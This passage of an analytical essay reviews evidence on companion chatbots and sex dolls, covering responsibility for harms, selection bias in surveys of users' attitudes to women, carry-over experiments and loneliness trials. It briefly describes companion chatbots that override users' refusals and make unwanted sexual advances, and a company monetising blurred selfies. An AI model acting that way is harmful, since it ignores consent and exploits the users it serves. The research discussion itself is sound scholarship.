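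If the chatbot can't be guilty, someone else has to be responsible for what it does. Zhang and colleagues classify the chatbot as a perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, depending on who started the harmful exchange and how far the chatbot took part. This usefully separates an unprompted advance from a scene that the user began. But "perpetrator" is a misleading name for a program, because it draws attention away from the company that runs it.

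A company's responsibility depends on what it decided and what it knew. Replika's maker chose the model, added the blurred selfies and set the price of seeing them. It could perhaps have called the first unwanted advances an accident, but complaints had appeared in its public reviews since 2017, and failing to fix a problem that customers keep reporting is negligence. Selling the blurred selfies was worse than negligence because the company planned it.

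Character creators and users can share responsibility with the company. Someone who publishes a violently jealous character should expect it to frighten a stranger, and a user who asks for a jealous boyfriend has little reason to complain when he acts jealous. But that user hasn't agreed to have "stop" ignored, and on a hosted service only the company can ensure that characters obey it for every user.

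## Whether use changes how people treat others

A companion that ignores "stop" wrongs its user, but critics of sex robots worried more about harm to other people. They expected users to treat real women the way they had practised treating a machine. That prediction can be tested, though most of the data so far come from doll owners.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that using a companion chatbot causes people to treat others worse than they would have otherwise. Researchers can't observe how users would have behaved without the app, so they usually compare them with people who don't use it. Many of the problems with the evidence come from this comparison.

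In a commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School, Kuznetsova argues that users could practise violating an AI girlfriend's boundaries, and that violence that seems acceptable in a virtual space could come to seem normal towards real people. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, suggest a milder mechanism, by which users could become worse partners even without rehearsing cruelty. Chatbots make only superficial requests, so their users miss practice in negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one, and undesirable behaviour may be reinforced.

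The claim has three rivals:

- **Outlet:** people who want to dominate or coerce someone do it to a machine, and so do it less to people.
- **No effect:** people keep the two apart, much as readers of crime novels don't take up murder.
- **Selection:** people who already hold certain attitudes are more likely to choose the product, so users differ from non-users before they start.

Selection effects can operate alongside any of the other explanations. A companion could also lead some users to treat others worse and some to treat them better, so the average effect might be zero.

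### How selection alone produces a gap

Suppose that 2,000 of a town's 10,000 men are hostile towards women, and that companion chatbots have no effect on anyone's attitudes. Suppose also that the hostile men like the idea of a girlfriend who can't leave, so 30% of them sign up, compared with 10% of the other men.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 men, 2,000 are hostile before any of them signs up for a companion chatbot. If 600 of the hostile men and 800 of the others sign up, 43% of users are hostile, compared with 1,400 of the 8,600 non-users, or 16%. A survey would find hostility more than two and a half times as common among users, even though the chatbots caused none of it.

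Now suppose the companions helped 100 of the hostile users lose their hostility. The share of users who are hostile would fall to 36%, still more than double the share among everyone else, and a headline could still link companion use to hostility.

Selection can also hide harm. If unusually gentle men bought a product that made them more aggressive, they might then look average. Measuring the same men before and after they bought it would help in both cases, but none of the doll studies did this.

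### Doll owners compared with other men

*Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a 2020 review, found that only five of 29 publications on sex dolls were empirical studies of their use. These five relied on self-reports from current or potential users.

Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022), in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions*, made the first systematic comparison between doll owners and other men. They advertised on forums for doll owners and for people with niche sexual interests, and told readers that the survey would examine whether society's beliefs about doll ownership were accurate. Between January 2019 and November 2020, 270 people opened the survey. The final sample was 158 men, after the researchers excluded women, people who owned only childlike dolls, people who reported an exclusive sexual interest in children, people who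 skipped the questions on sexual aggression, and one person who claimed to own 300 dolls.

The 135 men without dolls came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They received £2.40 each, while the owners received nothing. Most of the owners lived in the United States, and most of the men without dolls lived in Britain. The owners were about four years older on average, and 20% of them had separated or divorced, compared with 3% of the men without dolls.

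To measure willingness to commit sexual aggression, Harper and colleagues had each man read five scenarios, ranging from harassment to rape, and imagine himself as the perpetrator. He then rated how aroused he would be, how much he would enjoy it and whether he would do the same. Other questionnaires asked about beliefs common among sex offenders, such as "Most women cannot be trusted".

| Measure | Owners | Non-owners | Gap in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
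|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to commit sexual aggression (1 to 7) | 1.74 | 1.82 | 0.08 lower | No |
| Arousal at coercive fantasies (−3 to +3) | −1.98 | −2.13 | 0.10 higher | No |
| Seeing women as sex objects (1 to 5) | 2.12 | 1.89 | 0.33 higher | Yes |
| Sexual entitlement (1 to 5) | 2.10 | 1.95 | 0.33 higher | Yes |
| Seeing women as unknowable (1 to 5) | 2.88 | 2.63 | 0.30 higher | Yes |
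| Sexual self-esteem | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.22 lower | No |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. With a gap of 0.33 standard deviations, a randomly chosen owner would outscore a randomly chosen non-owner about 59 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. So the owners objectified women somewhat more, but both groups mostly disagreed with the statements. The entitlement result is less reliable than the other two because answers to the items on that scale were not very consistent with one another.

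The raw averages hardly support the claim in Harper and colleagues' abstract that doll owners scored lower on sexual aggression. The claim holds only after adjustment, in a model that predicts whether a man owns a doll from all his other answers at once. With everything else equal, each extra point on the aggression scale roughly halved the odds that he owned one (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.87). Lower sexual self-esteem also predicted ownership in this model, while objectification no longer did.

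Adjusting for objectification could hide the harm that critics fear. Suppose a doll teaches a man to see women as objects, and this makes him more willing to force sex on them. The adjusted model compares him with a man who objectifies women just as much but has no doll, so it leaves out any harm the doll caused by making him objectify women more. The unadjusted comparison is a better starting point, and it shows no difference in aggression.

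Harper and colleagues found some support for the outlet hypothesis. They drew on a theory that sexual offending needs both a motive and something that removes restraint, and tested whether the link between doll ownership and aggression depended on a man's other traits. Owners reported less willingness to commit aggression than non-owners among men who firmly rejected the idea that male sex drive is uncontrollable, and among men who didn't see the world as dangerous. The groups were alike at average and high levels of these beliefs. But the team ran this kind of test on each of its roughly 17 measures, and about one of those would come out significant by chance. It is also odd that the difference appeared only among the men who seem to need an outlet least.

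About 39% of the non-owners, 53 men, said they would be interested in owning a doll. Comparing owners with only those men would have removed some of the selection bias, although the small group would have made it a rough test.

Harper and colleagues accept that owners may have described themselves favorably because they already face stigma. *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study* adds that some owners join studies to change public opinion. It also reports that a small but significant number of owners identify as anti-feminist and see dolls as an escape from feminism's supposed oppression, and that researchers keen to defend dolls have tended to pass over this.

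Forum samples leave out many people who have used sex dolls. In a German survey cited in the 2020 review, 9% of men said they had ever used one. Few of them can be regulars on an owners' forum, and someone who used a doll once and lost interest probably never joined. Forums attract people to whom dolls matter a great deal, so even honest answers might describe an unusual minority of users.

On balance, Harper and colleagues' results count against the view that doll owners are likely rapists. But a survey taken at one time can't separate the effects of owning a doll from the traits of the men who buy one. The results therefore don't show that dolls are harmless, and critics can't cite the finding on objectification as proof of harm.

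### Dolls as toys and dolls as partners

Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss, of the University of Duisburg-Essen, asked whether it matters how owners think of their dolls. *Researchers “astonished” by the number of individuals who consider sex dolls* (Dolan, 2022) describes their survey of 217 users, about 92% of them men, with an average age of 43. Of these, 104 treated the doll as a sex toy, while the other 113 treated it as an ideal partner or a temporary substitute for a human one.

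The partner group was moderately more hostile towards women and attributed more human qualities to the doll. Within that group, those who saw their doll as more human agreed more with objectifying statements, such as that a woman's body is what they notice first. The link was weak, and it didn't appear among people who used the doll as a toy. In the researchers' statistical model, objectification accounted for the connection between humanising a doll and hostility to women. Treating a doll as a woman could lead a man to objectify women, but the reverse order fits the results equally well. A man who already resents women may prefer a doll as a partner and then attribute feelings to it.

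Desbuleux and Fuss also asked users how dolls had changed their image of women. About 70% said it had not changed, 6% said it had improved and 2.3% said it had worsened, while nearly 10% had become less interested in women. DocCheck, a German medical site, citing the hospital's press release, reports that almost 24% said their behaviour towards women had changed. Men who lived with a doll as a partner, in particular, felt more independent of women and found potential partners' bodies less attractive.

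These answers suggest that withdrawal is more common than growing contempt, which was one of Gutiu's two predictions. But they are weak evidence about contempt, because people are poor judges of how their own attitudes have changed. A man who has come to despise women may think he now sees them accurately. According to the press release, nearly 9% gave sexist or objectifying answers, several times the share who reported a change for the worse. Those men may have always held such views, or may not consider them a change for the worse. Desbuleux said that the cause remains unclear and that the question needs studies that follow people over time.

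The partner group seems to be the better guide to companion chatbot users, but the link between humanising a doll and hostility may not apply to them. A doll is silent, so its owner has to imagine its love and jealousy, and a man who does this at length may be unusual in other ways. A chatbot expresses love and jealousy itself, so attributing feelings to it takes much less imagination and probably reveals much less about the user.

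### Interest before anyone owns a robot

One way to detect selection is to study people who have never used the product, because using it can't have caused their attitudes. Connor Leshner and Jessica Johnson did this for sex robots in *Technically in love* (2024), an online survey of 212 people. They measured hostile sexism, an openly antagonistic attitude towards women, and asked participants about their interest in friendship or sex with hypothetical humanlike robots.

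People with more hostile sexism showed more interest in sex with a robot, particularly if they were men. The effect was small. Each additional standard deviation of hostile sexism was associated with 0.16 of a standard deviation more interest. In an earlier thesis, Leshner (2021) found that hostile sexism explained part of the gap between men's and women's interest.

Dolan (2024) reports in *Sexist men show a greater interest in "robosexuality," study finds* that the participants were undergraduates at a university in western Canada. Most people found sex robots fairly unappealing, and Leshner thought the study was too small to guide policy without a larger replication. Being interested in an imaginary robot is also very different from buying one.

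Still, this is the most direct evidence of selection in the literature on robots. If hostile men are keener to begin with, some of the objectification among doll owners probably predates the doll. But hostile sexism was associated with less interest in having a robot as a friend, so an app sold as a girlfriend might attract hostile men while one sold as a friend deterred them. A study that combined the two kinds of app would miss this difference.

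### What pornography research can add

Researchers have debated the same causal claim about pornography for decades, with far more data. Kuznetsova treats the question as settled, writing that "we know" internet pornography has increased sexual violence. Harper and colleagues cite reviews by Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley that suggest otherwise. As pornography became more common in many Western societies, rates of sexual violence fell.

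The two sides disagree partly because they rely on different kinds of study. Trends across a whole society can't show what pornography did to any one viewer, because policing, attitudes and much else changed over the same years, but they do make a large harmful effect hard to believe unless something offset it. Surveys of individuals have found that people who watch more pornography are more sexually aggressive, and reviewers who give those surveys more weight reach more worrying conclusions. But aggressive people may seek out more pornography, so the link may again reflect selection. Ferguson and Hartley argue that the surveys suggesting harm have flawed methods or theory, or suffer from biased citation.

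Harper and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which using pornography to feed deviant fantasies was linked to acting on them only among people who scored high on psychopathy. If companions work in a similar way, a study of typical users could find no average effect even if a small group treated others worse.

Research on pornography gives some reason to doubt predictions of a large effect on everyone, but it doesn't rule out an effect on a few people. It is an imperfect guide because a viewer watches what other people do, whereas a companion's user decides what to say next and gets an answer. Practice might teach more than watching does, but this is a guess that the pornography studies didn't test.

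### Attitudes to women among chatbot users

The closest evidence on attitudes comes from *Digital companions* (Arvidsson, 2026), a supervised student paper at Durham University. Arvidsson surveyed 401 men in the UK aged 18 to 25, recruiting 337 through Prolific and 64 through community channels. A 12-item scale measured "relational AI use", meaning how much the men experienced AI as a social presence. One item reads, "I think of my AI as something like a companion or friend."

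Men who related to AI in this way tended to be more sexist. The correlation with hostile sexism was 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.35 with a general sense of entitlement and 0.27 with benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection and belong in traditional roles. Each link remained when Arvidsson included all three attitudes in one model, which accounted for a quarter of the variation in relational use.

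This is a much stronger association than any in the doll studies. The gap in objectification that Harper and colleagues found would convert to a correlation of only about 0.16. The result also seems to conflict with the findings on Canadian students, among whom those higher in hostile sexism were less interested in a robot friend. Perhaps men's answers about a hypothetical robot friend poorly predict how they use ChatGPT, or perhaps the two samples just differ.

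Arvidsson mostly suggests that men's existing attitudes draw them to relational use of AI. An entitled man may like a partner who rarely challenges him, and a man who sees dealings with women as a contest may prefer something more predictable. Use could also come first, and Arvidsson cites a theory that giving orders to machines makes people feel more entitled. The survey can't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't measure companion app use specifically, since a man could score high on relational use by confiding in a general assistant, with no romance involved. Some people also tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which would raise the scores for sexism and relational use together. That is unlikely to explain the whole link, because men who scored high on relational use scored lower on a separate scale of treating AI as a mere tool.

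In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), some users worried that the way men treat female chatbots could make objectifying women seem normal outside the chats. One complained about how the men in online Replika communities talk about women. Another, a 40-year-old woman who used Replika, saw rights for AI as a way of "protecting humans from moral degeneration by abusing AI". These are opinions about other users, so they show little more than that users, as well as outsiders, have this fear.

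Some users do abuse their companion chatbots. *AI Will Always Love You* quotes a user who berated his Replika girlfriend whenever she tried to speak up, and who swore that "it went on for hours". Nobody knows whether he treated people better or worse afterwards, so his case could fit either the harm hypothesis or the outlet hypothesis.

### Expectations of partners and beliefs about consent

There is little evidence on whether companion chatbots change what users expect of a human partner. In research that Chen and Hiniker review, loneliness, isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships were among the main reasons people turned to an AI companion. So a user who finds human partners disappointing may have felt that way before downloading the app. One user interviewed for *Fast-Food Intimacy* said the AI boyfriend "would gently guide me to open up". Attention like that could raise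 someone's expectations of men offline, but this user's praise for the chatbot doesn't show that it did.

Higher expectations wouldn't always be harmful. If a woman learns from a chatbot that a boyfriend might ask how her day went, and then expects this of real boyfriends, she has arguably gained something. Expecting obedience would be different because no partner should meet that standard. A questionnaire that measured only whether expectations had risen would not distinguish between the two.

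No published study appears to have measured whether using a companion changes what people believe about consent or how they respond when a person refuses. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because much of the argument about sex robots was about what users would learn from a machine that always agrees or whose refusals can be overridden. Neither Sparrow's prediction about rape nor Peeters and Haselager's hope that practice would build compassion has been tested on companions.

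### Experiments on carry-over

Random assignment avoids selection bias because users' attitudes don't affect which group they are placed in. A few experiments have used it to look for carry-over from how people treat chatbots to how they treat other people, but none involved romance.

For *How Human is AI?* (2026), Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges recruited American supervisors and gave them two tasks to do with GPT-4o. The supervisors wrote a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, then asked for advice on whether the company should warn its customers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to praise the chatbot, blame it and say it should be ashamed, express anger at it, or stay neutral. Afterwards, everyone had five minutes to write a reply, without AI, to an email from Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had forgotten an important safety test.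 To detect AI use, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and excluded the 19 replies that contained it.

In the remaining 151 emails, people who had blamed the chatbot were more hostile to Jamie than people who had praised it. The average hostility rating was 2.08 after blame and 1.21 after praise, and the average disappointment rating was 2.78 after blame and 1.61 after praise. So the way someone talks to a machine can affect how they talk to a person a few minutes later.

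How far this supports the critics depends on what carried over from the tasks. The reported difference is between blame and praise, so blaming may have made people harsher or praising may have made them gentler. Participants had also just been told to adopt a tone for two tasks, and some may have kept it up because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Jamie had made a real mistake at work, so some criticism may have been reasonable. A short-lived habit of scolding is also quite different from a lasting change in how a man treats his girlfriend, though the experiment does make it harder to claim that there is no effect.

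Being pleasant to a humanlike machine may not make people kinder either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites an experiment in which people who watched a robot dance were afterwards more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers than people who watched it move objects. Seeing a machine as more human may have lowered their idea of what a human is. This resembles the worry about dolls, but the participants had only watched a video.

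Guingrich and Graziano's own study comes closest so far to a proper test. They randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The word-game group provided a comparison without AI. Two of the best-known studies of whether companions worsen social skills or replace human company had no such group, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out. By the end, Replika had made no significant overall difference to people's social health or relationships.

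Participants who saw Replika as more human reported a bigger impact on their dealings with family and friends. This resembles the finding about dolls, but the main measure of impact didn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Someone who thought Replika had helped a great deal got the same score as someone who thought it had done a great deal of harm. The researchers also didn't assign participants to see the chatbot as human, so this part of the study is open to the same doubts about selection as a survey.

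The overall result is reassuring only about large and fairly quick effects. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is bigger than the gap in objectification between doll owners and other men. The listed measures covered loneliness, social competence, self-esteem and attitudes to AI, but not attitudes to women or consent.

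Another month-long study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), found that people's responses to their own companion chatbots carried over strongly to a generic chatbot not designed for companionship. From the third week, participants responded to the two in increasingly similar ways. People evidently generalise from one chatbot to another, but generalising from a chatbot to a person is a much bigger step.

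### A trial that could settle it

A better trial would start with adults who are about to begin using a romantic companion. Many participants in the Replika study might never have chosen one, and the effect on people who wouldn't use a product is of little interest. Researchers would measure everyone before the first conversation and then randomly assign them to one of four groups:

1. a companion whose refusals give way when the user persists
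2. the same companion, except that its refusals hold
3. a friendly chatbot that doesn't do romance
4. a waiting list, with access to a companion at the end

Comparing the first two groups would test the argument about consent, since they differ only in what happens after a "no". Comparing both with the friendly chatbot group would show whether romance adds anything to the effect of talking to a machine, and the waiting list would show what happens without any chatbot. The trial should last at least six months, because three weeks is little time to change how someone thinks about sex.

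The trial would include questionnaires on hostile sexism and consent, but participants could guess what the researchers hoped to hear, so it would also need to observe behaviour. A participant might negotiate with a stranger who turns down a request, while raters who don't know which group he is in count how often he asks again. A participant's partner, if willing to take part, could report separately on whether he listens, compromises and accepts a refusal.

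The rival explanations predict different results. If use makes people worse, the companion groups should deteriorate relative to the waiting list, and the group whose companion gives in to them should probably do worst. If companions are an outlet, users who began with hostile or coercive attitudes should improve more than similar people on the waiting list. If use has no effect, the groups should differ by no more than a margin the researchers set in advance. If selection is the explanation, the volunteers should already differ on the first day from a random sample of people the same age who don't want a companion.

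The main obstacle to measuring such effects is sample size. Under the usual assumptions, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people in each group, and detecting one of 0.1 takes nearly 1,600. Effects that small could still matter across millions of users. A university would struggle to pay for studies this large, but a chatbot provider wouldn't. Chai Research's engagement tests used groups of 10,000 new users, and a company could test refusals in much the same way if users agreed to take part and outsiders analysed the results.

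Some people will object to giving anyone a companion that gives in after saying no. But the volunteers would already be about to start using a commercial product that may well do the same, and the researchers could stop the trial early if one group began to do badly. Including teenagers would be harder to justify, so the trial would provide little evidence about the users with the least experience of real relationships.

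Even a large trial couldn't measure effects on rape directly, because rapes are too rare among a few thousand people over six months and few perpetrators would report them. It would have to measure attitudes and less serious behaviour, such as whether someone keeps asking after a refusal. If those didn't change, it would be much less plausible that companions will cause sexual violence by changing ordinary users, though the trial could still miss a rare effect on a few dangerous men.

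## Whether companions relieve loneliness or deepen it

Gutiu predicted that some men would withdraw from other people once they had a sex robot, while David Levy expected the robots to comfort people who had nobody. Both could be right, because loneliness is the feeling of having less connection than one wants, while isolation means having few contacts. A person can be lonely despite seeing colleagues all day, or content while rarely seeing anyone. A companion chatbot could therefore make its user less lonely but more isolated. It could also relieve loneliness for an hour without changing how lonely the user is a month later.

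Researchers usually measure loneliness with questionnaires such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which includes statements like "I am no longer close to anyone". They measure isolation by asking how many people someone sees, or how much time they spend with them.

### What people hoped and feared from sex robots

In *Love and Sex with Robots*, Levy argued that very many people are unhappy because they have no one to love and no one who loves them, and that a robot that behaved lovingly would make them happier. This assumes that loving behaviour from a machine would bring lasting relief, and that these people would otherwise have stayed alone. Levy could not test either assumption in 2007.

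Nancy Jecker, a philosopher at the University of Washington, argued more narrowly in *Nothing to Be Ashamed Of* (2021) that offering sex robots to older people with disabilities would be a reasonable way to support their dignity. In her view, justice requires a society to help everyone reach a minimum level of certain basic capabilities, including good health, a range of emotions and bonds with others. Sexuality contributes to several of these. Age and disability can make sex with a partner difficult or impossible, and others tend to overlook the loss because they assume that old people have no interest in sex.

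Jecker's argument doesn't depend on a robot being as good as a partner or curing loneliness, but it only partly applies to companion chatbots. A chatbot can't touch anyone, so it does little for the physical side of what she had in mind. But it can offer affection and flirtation to someone who rarely leaves the house, at a far lower price than a robot.

In *I, Sex Robot* (2018), the doctors Chantal Cox-George and Susan Bewley examined health claims about sex robots and found no studies of the robots' effects on health. They doubted that a machine that can only imitate desire would meet anyone's need for intimacy, and they advised against clinical use until someone had tested the supposed benefits. That was sensible given the lack of evidence. Studies of companion chatbots now exist, although most concern friendship or general conversation, not romance.

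### What doll owners say about company

Some doll owners had already reported something like the comfort Levy promised. *Beyond the Sex Doll* (Langcaster-James and Bentley, 2018), an online survey of 83 owners, found that many valued the doll's company as well as sex. Langcaster-James and Bentley proposed the word "allodoll" for a doll whose role goes beyond sex. About half the users in Desbuleux and Fuss's survey treated the doll as a partner. Some owners in Harper and colleagues' study had separated or divorced, so they may have acquired the doll after a relationship ended.

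These owners are the best judges of whether they enjoy a doll's company, but their accounts can't show whether they became less lonely, since no researcher measured their loneliness before they bought the doll. Some men who lived with a doll as a partner felt more independent of women, which Levy might count as a success and Gutiu would call withdrawal.

### Trials lasting two to four weeks

For the newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked some to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, and used a browser extension to block the sites.

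Loneliness fell slightly more in the 14-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. That group also reported seeing more people in person, without spending noticeably less time at work. Two weeks after they got AI back, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Once the chatbot was gone, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. So the trial supports substitution, meaning that AI takes time or attention that would otherwise have gone to people. But the substitution was mostly in practical tasks rather than romance, and few critics of sex robots would have looked for it there.

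The result is fairly fragile. Participants knew what they were giving up, and those who gave it up for two weeks earned $80 for doing so, so some may have expected to feel better or deliberately filled the time. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, although an analysis that corrected for this gave similar estimates. Mood and general well-being did not change. In the 14-day group, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

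Giving up a romantic companion chatbot might help more than giving up a work tool, because a companion competes more directly with friends and partners. But it might also make people lonelier, at least for a while, because they would lose something they treated as company.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a second trial, in which Li's team assigned 296 first-term students at the University of British Columbia to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting Sam, a chatbot designed to be a good friend; texting a randomly chosen fellow first-year; or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a fellow student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as those who kept the journal. Li told the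 university that the team had thought the chatbot might help as much as a student (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

Sam failed to relieve loneliness despite its warm messages. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the chatbot's messages contained more empathy than the human partners' did, and that students were in a less negative mood straight after texting it. But the students expressed far less empathy to Sam than to each other, and the researchers suspect that looking after someone else is part of what makes a person feel connected. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of the human pairs swapped contact details when the trial ended.

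The human partners had an advantage because they had met the students briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with. If the three groups were about equal in size, the trial would probably have missed any benefit smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The trial is good evidence that a supportive chatbot is less effective than a new acquaintance, but weaker evidence that the chatbot has no lasting effect.

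The trial in which Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to Replika or word games also measured loneliness, using the full 20-item UCLA scale. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness after three weeks. After one week, however, the Replika group wanted company more, averaging 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. There was a similar gap after two weeks, but not after three. Replika may have given people a taste for conversation, or it may have left them wanting to talk to a person instead. Either way, one would expect the opposite result if a companion quickly satisfied the need for other people.

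The largest trial compared versions of ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Their first report, in March 2025, described some benefits of voice and some effects of conversation type. The revised version of October 2025 reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

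People who used the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but they chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may simply have talked to it longer. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial also couldn't show whether having one is better than having none.

### Relief after a single conversation

The most favourable experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), measured loneliness immediately before and after a single 15-minute session. In April 2023, participants talked to a chatbot, talked to a stranger online, watched YouTube or did nothing. They answered three questions from the UCLA scale, which the researchers scored out of 100.

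| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 lower |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 lower |
| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 lower |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 lower (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 higher |

Chatting with a model that is fairly primitive by today's standards relieved loneliness about as much as chatting with a stranger. Participants also felt less lonely after talking to the chatbot than they had expected.

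Some details of the study weaken the result. The team recruited 601 people and excluded about half for failing a comprehension check, though the findings held when the researchers included them. Anyone who couldn't find a human partner within a minute was sent to the disguised chatbot, so assignment wasn't fully random. The human partner was another paid participant, who may not have offered much comfort. Participants also answered the same questions twice within fifteen minutes, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

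In another of the team's experiments, a companion reduced loneliness over a week of daily conversations. The team also varied the chatbot's manner. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a useless chatbot had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one reduced loneliness slightly, and a warm one reduced it most. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to feeling heard.

### Surveys that follow users for a year

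None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks, so the evidence on longer use comes mostly from people who chose to use companions themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. The survey asked how much the chatbot had become part of daily life, whether people used it for company and how much they confided in it. It also measured general well-being, with a score that includes loneliness among other things.

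People who used the chatbot intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for company a year later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person (a correlation-like coefficient of −0.17, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The indirect link between chatbot use and well-being, through time spent with people, was only −0.02.

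This is the most direct evidence of substitution among companion users, but it is weak. The researchers asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use rose before time with people fell. Someone might turn to Character.AI because their friends had moved away. Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. Almost two thirds of the original participants had also dropped out by then, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them.

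In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times in a year to work out whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. On a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that loneliness and chatbot use may feed each other. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is better than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

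In an earlier survey by the Character.AI team, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,131 users, 237 of whom also donated their chat logs. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 68% of the donated sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play. People often seem to use a chatbot as a companion without thinking of that as the purpose.

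Users who gave companionship as their main reason had lower well-being, by about 0.48 on a standardised scale, and the difference was larger among those who confided more. People with smaller social networks were more likely to give that reason. But intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, so why people use chatbots may matter more than how much. The survey can't support the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), because the researchers questioned people only once and couldn't tell whether anyone's loneliness had worsened.

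Some companion users already have a partner, as did everyone in Willoughby and colleagues' survey of young Americans. The heaviest users in the survey had less stable relationships, which could be because the companion took time from the partner or because people in failing relationships looked for comfort elsewhere. For users like these, the worry about substitution is more that they will neglect their partner than that they will never find one.

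Substitution also affects people who never use a chatbot. If a man spends his evenings with a companion chatbot, his wife and friends lose his company, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their year-long study. A survey of users would miss that loneliness. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, concludes that chatbots displacing human contact is documented for some groups of users but not yet measured as an effect on whole populations, which seems about right.

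### Why the results seem to conflict

Headlines about these studies contradict one another more than the studies do. The trials gave people different things and compared them with different alternatives.

| Trial | What participants did | Compared with | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI assistants | Giving them up for one day | 14 days | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
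| Li | Texted a supportive chatbot | A journal, or texting a student | 14 days | No better than the journal, worse than the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatted with Replika | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Used one version of ChatGPT | Other versions of ChatGPT | 28 days | No significant difference |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Had one chat with a chatbot | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | 15 minutes | 6.8 points lower out of 100, about the same as with a person |

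A chatbot compares well with 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier, but poorly with a friendly student in the same situation. Both comparisons are fair. The first is relevant to someone who will spend the evening alone regardless, and the second to a university deciding how to help its new students.

The trials and surveys also had different participants. Most people in the trials had not gone looking for a companion, and many weren't especially lonely. Survey respondents had chosen to use the app, often for months or years, and may have been lonelier before they started. Similar selection effects make doll owners hard to compare with other men. The amount of use also varied. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants to use a companion for ten minutes a day, so we can learn little from their results about someone who talks to one until three in the morning.

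Timing explains the sharpest contrast, between relief within 15 minutes and no change over two or three weeks. Three hypothetical people, Ana, Ben and Carla, each have a loneliness score of 40 out of 100. Each chat with a companion lowers loneliness by 7 points, roughly the drop De Freitas and colleagues found; the other numbers are invented. Ana and Ben both talk to a companion every evening. Ana sees her friends as often as before, but Ben gradually stops going to a weekly dinner with his sister, and his usual level of loneliness rises by 4 points over the month. Carla doesn't use a companion.

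| | Day 1, before chat | Day 1, after chat | Day 30, before chat | Day 30, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 33 | 40 | 33 |
| Ben | 40 | 33 | 44 | 37 |
| Carla | 40 | (no chat) | 40 | (no chat) |

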